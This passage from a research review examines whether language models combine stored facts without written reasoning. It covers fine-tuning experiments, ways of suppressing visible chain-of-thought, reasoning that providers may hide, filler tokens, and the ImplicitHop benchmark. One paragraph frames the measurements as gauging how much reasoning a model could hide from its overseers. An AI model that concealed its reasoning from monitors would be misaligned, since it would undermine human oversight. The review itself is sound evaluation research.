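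They offer two reasons to think that fine-tuned facts are fairly normal. First, the 30 wordings should teach the fact itself instead of a particular sentence. Second, other weaknesses appear both in facts learned during original training and in facts learned during fine-tuning. For example, models that learn "A is B" often can't answer questions about B.

The studies that train from scratch are stronger evidence against the claim that fine-tuning causes the failures. Karmim and colleagues' held-out facts were part of the model's original training, and it still couldn't combine them. But these models are tiny, and their training text is repetitive. Their failures could depend on how much training they get, too. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that small models could learn to answer two- to four-hop questions latently, but the training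 data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops.

The critics' best evidence is an experiment in which Shi fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on facts it already knew. On questions whose two facts the model could recall before fine-tuning, its two-hop accuracy fell from 75% to 57%. The facts were neither new nor artificial, so fine-tuning itself must have made them harder to combine. Some of the drop may reflect a general decline in ability, since the model also got worse at related and unrelated questions.

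Shi also tried a different training method, which pushes the model to represent "the person's country" the same way as the country's name. With this method, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the semi-synthetic benchmark was 49% instead of 17%. A low score after ordinary fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of what the same model could do with the same facts. The 49% isn't an estimate of ordinary composition either, because the method was designed to help the second hop.

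Models also usually know less about an invented entity than a real one. Hay appears in only two facts, while Finland appears in a huge number, sometimes as the subject and sometimes as the answer. Familiarity helps even with single facts. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model learned medical terms more accurately if it already had some latent knowledge of them. But trouble learning single facts can't fully explain two-hop failures, because models in the invented-fact experiments usually recalled those facts almost perfectly.

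Comparing the experiments shows why the dispute is hard to settle:

| Experiment | Bridge entity | How the model learned the second fact | Single-hop accuracy | Latent two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues, two invented facts | Invented | Fine-tuning, on its own | Near 100% | Chance |
| Karmim and colleagues, held-out people | Invented | Training from scratch, on its own | 37–97% | 1–2% |
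| Zhang and colleagues, second fact without practice | Invented | Training from scratch, on its own | Near 100% | Near chance |
| Dai and colleagues | Real | Fine-tuning, on its own | 97–100% | 5–18% |
| Balesni and colleagues, real second fact | Real | Original training | Over 99% (first), about 65% (second) | About 20% |
| Shi, replaced first fact | Real | Original training | 97–100% (first), 86–91% (second) | 30% |

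In the first two rows, the model has learned little about the bridge, and training never used the second fact as a second hop. In the last two, the bridge is familiar and training probably did use the second fact that way, so either difference could explain the better results. The other two experiments help separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues' entities were invented, but the model had seen them often, since each had 20 facts and served as the bridge in about 137 two-hop training questions on average. The model still failed when training hadn't used the second fact as a second hop, so familiarity with the bridge wasn't enough, at least for a small model with symbolic facts. Dai and colleagues' models did somewhat better with real bridges and second facts that training hadn't used this way. That may mean that a real bridge helps a little, but many of their entities are obscure,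 and the studies differ in too many other ways for a close comparison.

Successes are much more useful evidence than failures. The semi-synthetic result shows that at least one ordinary 8-billion-parameter model can combine separately learned facts, and failures in other experiments don't change that. The failures support the narrower conclusion that a model may be unable to combine two facts it recalls perfectly if it learned the second only in isolation. They don't show how often this happens with real facts, because nobody knows which real facts a large model has used as second hops during training.

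Shi's results include one apparent exception, but many of the successes may be repetition of a newly learned name. When the new fact was the second hop, models given ordinary fine-tuning answered the two-hop question correctly 81–89% of the time, even though they had learned that fact only on its own. The correct answer was the name the model had just learned to produce, and Shi trained each case separately. The same models kept only 26–42% of their right answers to questions about the same relation for other subjects.

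A clearer test would teach a model many invented facts about real countries at once, each with a different answer and only as a single-hop fact. Researchers could then ask two-hop questions that combine these facts with the birth countries of invented people. If the model succeeded, familiarity with the bridge country would be enough for composition. If it failed, but succeeded after seeing the same facts as second hops in questions about other people, that practice would be the better explanation.

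## Measuring answers given without written reasoning

A latent composition rate is only meaningful if the model answers without first writing down the bridge entity. If it replies to the "Imagine" question with "John Lennon's wife, Yoko Ono", it has written Lennon's name before giving the answer, so the second hop becomes an ordinary single-hop question. Chat models tend to write out their reasoning, so researchers have to prevent this, and their method can change the score considerably.

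### Getting a model to answer at once

Yang and colleagues wrote their SOCRATES questions as unfinished sentences, which a base model will continue. For chat models, they put a blank at the end and added the instruction "Write down only what goes in the blank." They tried several formats by hand, and this one suppressed written reasoning best.

Other researchers start the prompt with few-shot examples, which are other questions, each followed immediately by its answer. The model tends to copy this pattern. Greenblatt gave Gemini models 20 such examples because this made them reason much less often. Yang and colleagues used none, in case the choice of examples biased the answers. This concern is reasonable because several examples with Nobel laureates as answers could make the model more likely to name another one.

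A stronger method is prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply, such as "Answer:", and letting the model continue from there. It also works on some models trained to reason before answering. For example, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, began Kimi K2.5's replies with an empty reasoning section so that it went straight to the answer.

Limiting the length of the reply also helps, but not enough by itself. Greenblatt allowed at most 20 tokens, which leaves room to write "Lennon" before "Ono", so Greenblatt also marked a reply wrong if anything but a stock phrase such as "the answer is" came before the answer.

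### Replies that contain reasoning anyway

Some models still write out a step. Asked who won the Nobel Prize in Medicine in the year Lagos State University was founded, Qwen 2 72B began a list of scientists with "1983: Barbara McClintock". The answer is correct, but the model wrote the year, which is the bridge entity, before giving it. Yang and colleagues detect such cases by searching each correct response for any name of the bridge entity that appears before the first name of the answer entity. They don't flag responses that name the bridge entity only after the answer.

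Researchers have to decide how to count replies that include the bridge entity. Suppose a model knows both facts behind 1,000 questions. It writes out the bridge entity for 100 of them and gets 90 of those right. It answers the other 900 immediately and gets 90 right.

| Treatment of replies that contain reasoning | Right answers | Questions counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept them | 180 | 1,000 | 18% |
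| Mark them all wrong | 90 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Drop only the right ones | 90 | 910 | 9.9% |
| Drop them all | 90 | 900 | 10% |

Yang and colleagues drop only the correct ones. The choice among the last three rows hardly matters in this example, because the model rarely writes out its reasoning, and the questions where it does are of ordinary difficulty.

Neither condition always holds. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 nested arithmetic problems and told it to answer without reasoning. In one setup, it reasoned in 61% of its replies anyway. After they dropped those replies, its accuracy on the remaining problems was 67%. When they prefilled "Answer:", it almost never reasoned, and its accuracy over all the problems was 57–58%, so the problems that remained after dropping replies were evidently easier. Marking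 the dropped replies wrong would have distorted the result far more, lowering accuracy to 26% (67% of the 39% it answered directly).

Prefilling avoids this choice, but several newer closed models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, don't allow it. In the same setup, Opus 4.6 reasoned in 90% of its replies and got 91% of the rest right. This result is very weak evidence about its latent arithmetic. A two-hop score for such a model is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how often it reasoned.

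### Reasoning that the company may hide

With a closed model, researchers see only what the company's software returns. The model might reason privately and return just the answer.

Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt prefilled the answer through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Greenblatt marked a response wrong if any reasoning came back with it, but OpenRouter might not have returned all the reasoning. Greenblatt put the chance that this had greatly inflated Gemini's results at a bit less than 10%.

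The four-hop questions in the same dataset provide a check for hidden reasoning. Every model scored at or near chance on them, which is below 5% by design. A model that reasons gets nearly all such questions right (Opus 4.5 scored over 95% at every length). So if Gemini had used hidden reasoning in a tenth of its answers, those answers alone should have given it a score of nearly 10% on the four-hop questions. If it used hidden reasoning in 5% of its answers, its latent two-hop accuracy would be about 58% instead of the measured 60%.

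This assumes that Gemini would reason equally often, and equally well, on short and long chains. With a 20-token limit, it might have had room to work through two hops but not four. However, Greenblatt also raised the limit substantially, and the results barely changed. The unusual setup could also have confused Gemini and lowered its score.

For OpenAI's models, Subramani relied on the company's count of reasoning tokens, which was zero for every answer. The models' errors support that count, because a model using hidden reasoning tokens should have solved the harder questions more reliably. Researchers don't have to rely on a company's count for models with public weights, because they can run those models on their own machines and see every token.

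### Greenblatt's questions chained through numbers

Greenblatt built the dataset in January 2026 by using whole numbers as bridges. Each question starts with a fact whose value is a number, such as an element's atomic number, the age at which someone died or how many representatives a US state has. A second template then uses that number to ask about something unrelated:

- which state was the Xth to join the Union
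- which element has atomic number X
- who won a particular award in the year 1900 + X

One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model has to recall that rubidium is element 37, add 37 to 1900, and recall who won in 1937. The addition is a small extra step that the term "two-hop" doesn't cover. Longer chains continue from a state to its motto, or from a prize winner to a date of birth.

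Greenblatt chose templates with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%, and applied the same rule to the intermediate values. Greenblatt also avoided descriptions that work as names.

Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and GPT-4 answered 9.7%. On three-hop questions they scored 34%, 7% and 3.9%.

These are raw accuracies. Greenblatt checked the single-hop questions only with Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% right. That model did worse than Opus 4 on the two-hop questions, so it failed more than two thirds of them despite knowing nearly every fact. Missing knowledge can't explain that, unless Opus 4.5 needed to reason before it could recall the single facts.

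GPT-4's low score of 9.7% is much harder to interpret. If it guessed correctly on 5% of the questions where it failed to join the facts, it composed only about 5% of the answers. If it never guessed correctly but knew both facts for only half of the questions, it composed the answers to about 19% of that half. The rise from 9.7% to 60% therefore probably includes some improvement in knowledge, but measuring how much would require single-hop scores for both models.

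The choice of facts also matters. Greenblatt made a version with better-known facts by keeping only the templates about states and elements and dropping a few of the starting questions. Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, which cut Gemini's lead from 29 points to one. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to Gemini being unusually good at recalling award winners, which the second version leaves out. Gemini's fall may not mean much, because the examples in the prompt also changed and its behaviour was somewhat erratic. But Opus 4's gain of 21 points is large, and it could come from better recall of the facts or from the facts being easier to combine.

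In a related experiment, Greenblatt compared adding two recalled numbers with using their sum to look up another fact. The numbers were facts such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died. Opus 4.5 got 86% of the sums right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, their scores fell to 7% and 36%. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but naming an element from its atomic number is easy by itself. The models could combine two separately recalled facts, but they usually failed when they had to use the result for another lookup.

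### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Greenblatt's main scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts that listed the numbers 1 to 300 after each question, so the models' answers weren't strictly immediate. These filler tokens are the same for every question and so carry no information about the answer, but the model can use the computation it does on them to work on the question.

| Model | Hops | No filler | Counting to 300 |
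|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the question several times helped about as much. For the sums of two facts, five copies of the question raised Opus 4.5's score from 65% to 85% when the prompt contained no examples. A model processes text from left to right, so when it reaches "Imagine" in the first copy of a question, it can't yet use the words that follow. In the second copy, it can use the whole question while processing each word.

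*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that filler did not improve the scores of two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, on common question-answering and maths tests. Results for newer models are mixed. Baherwani and colleagues tried counting tokens as filler on 13 of them, with arithmetic and multiplication problems. Opus 4.5 gained 10–11 points on each, while GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B made no significant gains on either. The type of filler also matters. Lists of animals or fruits cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from 91% to almost zero, because the model produced long texts instead of short answers. A two-hop test with an unsuitable filler could therefore produce many spurious failures.

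Brauer and colleagues tested something closer to a two-hop question. One of their questions asks for the last letter of the name of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such questions from 61% to 70%, and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%. (The second hop here requires spelling rather than another stored fact.)

### Whether filler changes what the test measures

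Because a standard model passes each token through its layers only once, filler gives it more places to work in parallel but doesn't lengthen the sequence of layers between the question and the answer. With chain of thought, a model that writes "Lennon" can then start the search for Lennon's spouse from the first layer.

Brauer and colleagues found signs of this difference inside DeepSeek V3. They gave it small systems of equations and used the logit lens to see where each intermediate value appeared. With filler, the values were spread over the filler positions, but they appeared in the same order across layers as when the model answered immediately. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before it was written. This is a visual comparison on one task, so it doesn't establish whether the same difference exists for two-hop questions about stored facts.

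The model also used what it computed over the filler. Brauer and colleagues paired questions that each asked for a fact plus the same number, then copied the internal states at the filler positions from one question to the other. With 100 dots of filler, this made the model give the answer to the question the states came from 13% of the time, and it greatly raised that answer's probability overall.

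A score with filler still seems to measure latent reasoning, but the model can do more computation before it answers. There are two reasons not to treat this score as equivalent to one for immediate answers.

Filler may improve recall as well as composition. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on questions that add a given number to a single fact, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. Some of that gain may come from better addition, but Gekhman and colleagues also found that repeating an empty sentence improved answers to questions that were mostly single-hop. For better recall alone to take Opus 4 from 17% to 31%, its success on each hop would have to rise by about 35%, for example from 74% to 100%. That rise seems too large, given that the model's successor recalled 99.7% of the facts. For Gemini, a rise from 88% to 100% would be enough, which is more plausible.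 Researchers could settle this by asking the single-hop questions with the same filler.

Some of the gain may also come from something other than work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked Qwen3-235B from using any earlier text while it processed the filler. In one setting its multiplication score still improved, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention. The instructions are a less likely cause, because Opus 4.5 gained just as much when the prompt didn't mention the filler and almost nothing when the filler came before the question.

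Which score to use depends on the purpose. Balesni and colleagues want to know how much reasoning a model can hide from the people overseeing it. A model in real use usually has a lot of other text to process before it acts, so the score with filler is more relevant to them, as Greenblatt also argues. But SOCRATES has no filler, so a comparison with it should use the scores without filler, which are 46% for Gemini and 17% for Opus 4. That comparison would still be rough because the questions differ so much.

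### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

Subramani's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol include a group of prompts that extend a single chain one fact at a time. In the shortest, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Longer versions replace Belgrade with a description, such as the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube, and then replace the Danube with the longest river through a particular city.

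| Start of the chain | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

The last two versions differ only in whether the model has to recall that Einstein was born in Ulm. Astra almost certainly knows this, so the fall from 62% to 20% probably comes from a failure to combine the facts. The design separates the two kinds of failure well without a full single-hop check, because each version adds a fact that researchers can ask about directly.

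However, each percentage comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, so it measures how consistently the model answers that question, not how many such questions it can answer. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so Astra's 20% on the longest version could be mostly guessing. Guessing can't explain the other results as easily, because all four versions have the same answer and Astra's accuracy rose steadily as the chain got shorter.

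Subramani suspects that Astra does better because it runs its layers more than once, which would give it more chances to look up a fact after finding the bridge. Looping in this way did greatly improve the small models that Zhang and colleagues trained. But Zhang and Chen found that an ordinary looped model still answered almost no questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example. Their successful models also had to pass the bridge entity to the second loop in the form the model normally reads words in. Looping may partly explain Astra's results, but it isn't enough in every design.

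### ImplicitHop: facts in memory and in the prompt

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compared joining facts from memory with joining facts the model has just read. It used 30 single-valued relations from Wikidata, such as a film's director or a person's birth year, to build chains of one to six facts about popular entities. A typical two-hop question asks what year the director of *Jaws* was born.

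They removed a chain if Wikidata directly linked two of its non-adjacent entities, or if an earlier entity's name contained a later one's. This left 200 chains of each length. They also checked each model on the single-hop questions, and used a chain to test a model's memory only if that model answered all of the chain's single-hop questions correctly. The results are therefore composition rates, unlike Greenblatt's.

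The comparison used invented names for every entity and stated the facts in the prompt. The prompt also included 16 decoy chains with the same relations, so the model had to follow the right chain from its start. Choosing a chain's ending at random would give the right answer about 6% of the time.

With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models combined two facts from memory in 37–64% of cases. All three got 100% when the facts were in the prompt.

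This contrast rules out several causes of spurious failure, because the models evidently understood two-hop questions, could answer in the required format and could carry out two steps without writing the first one down. Most of their failures from memory must therefore be related to how they find and use stored facts.

Unreliable recall is one possible explanation for the failures on two-hop questions. If it were the only cause of the 37–64% composition rates, the models would have to miss each fact 20–39% of the time, soon after answering a direct question about it. At that rate, the best model should have answered about 41% of the four-hop questions correctly (64% of 64%), but no model got more than 12%. Joining facts from memory seems to get harder with each extra step, beyond what a constant rate of forgetting would produce.

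When the facts are in the prompt, a model can find the line that mentions the starting entity, read the bridge entity's name there, and look for that name in another line. The name is already written out, much as it would be in a chain of thought. A model answering from memory has no such text to match, so the contrast between the two settings doesn't show that the models have a general ability to compose facts and merely lack access to their memories.

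The 37–64% may also be too high. Detkov and colleagues didn't search training text for documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer, or use ablated questions to find answers that a model could guess. Many articles about *Jaws* mention that Steven Spielberg was born in 1946, even if Wikidata has no direct link between the film and that year. The invented names rule out such shortcuts when the facts are in the prompt, so the true gap between the two conditions could be even larger than the measured one.

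Accuracy was higher in a third condition, where the researchers stated the facts in the prompt using real names, among real decoys. On six-hop chains, it was 36–71%, compared with 4–29% when the prompt used invented names and 2–6% when the models answered from memory. The models may have used what they remembered to support what they read. They may also have taken a shortcut by picking the ending they associated most strongly with the starting entity.

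Even the perfect score for two facts in the prompt depends on the task and the model. In another part of *ImplicitHop*, the prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50–60 points, and the model had to name any point exactly two steps from a given one. The same three models succeeded 9–40% of the time, compared with about 14% for a random choice. This task is harder because each point has several neighbours, and the model has to exclude points it could also reach in one step.

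Smaller models can fail on much simpler prompts. The November 2026 part of *Physics of Language Models* tested models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, with seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three said that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last was a question about a birth year. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The best models were right about 50% of the time, and most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

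Stronger models do better. Opus 4.5 made no errors on two- and three-hop questions when Greenblatt gave it a table of possible values for each hop and repeated the question and the tables. But when it had to recall the facts from memory, it answered fewer than a third of Greenblatt's two-hop questions correctly.

A version of ImplicitHop that states one fact in the prompt and leaves the other to memory could locate the difficulty more precisely. The prompt might state that Steven Spielberg directed an invented film, and the question would ask for the director's year of birth, which the model would have to recall. Another version could supply an invented fact about Spielberg and require the model to recall that he directed a real film. If accuracy fell mainly when the second fact was in memory, models would have trouble starting a recall from an entity that the question doesn't name. If it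 fell mainly when the first fact was in memory, they would have trouble identifying the bridge entity clearly enough to match it with the text.
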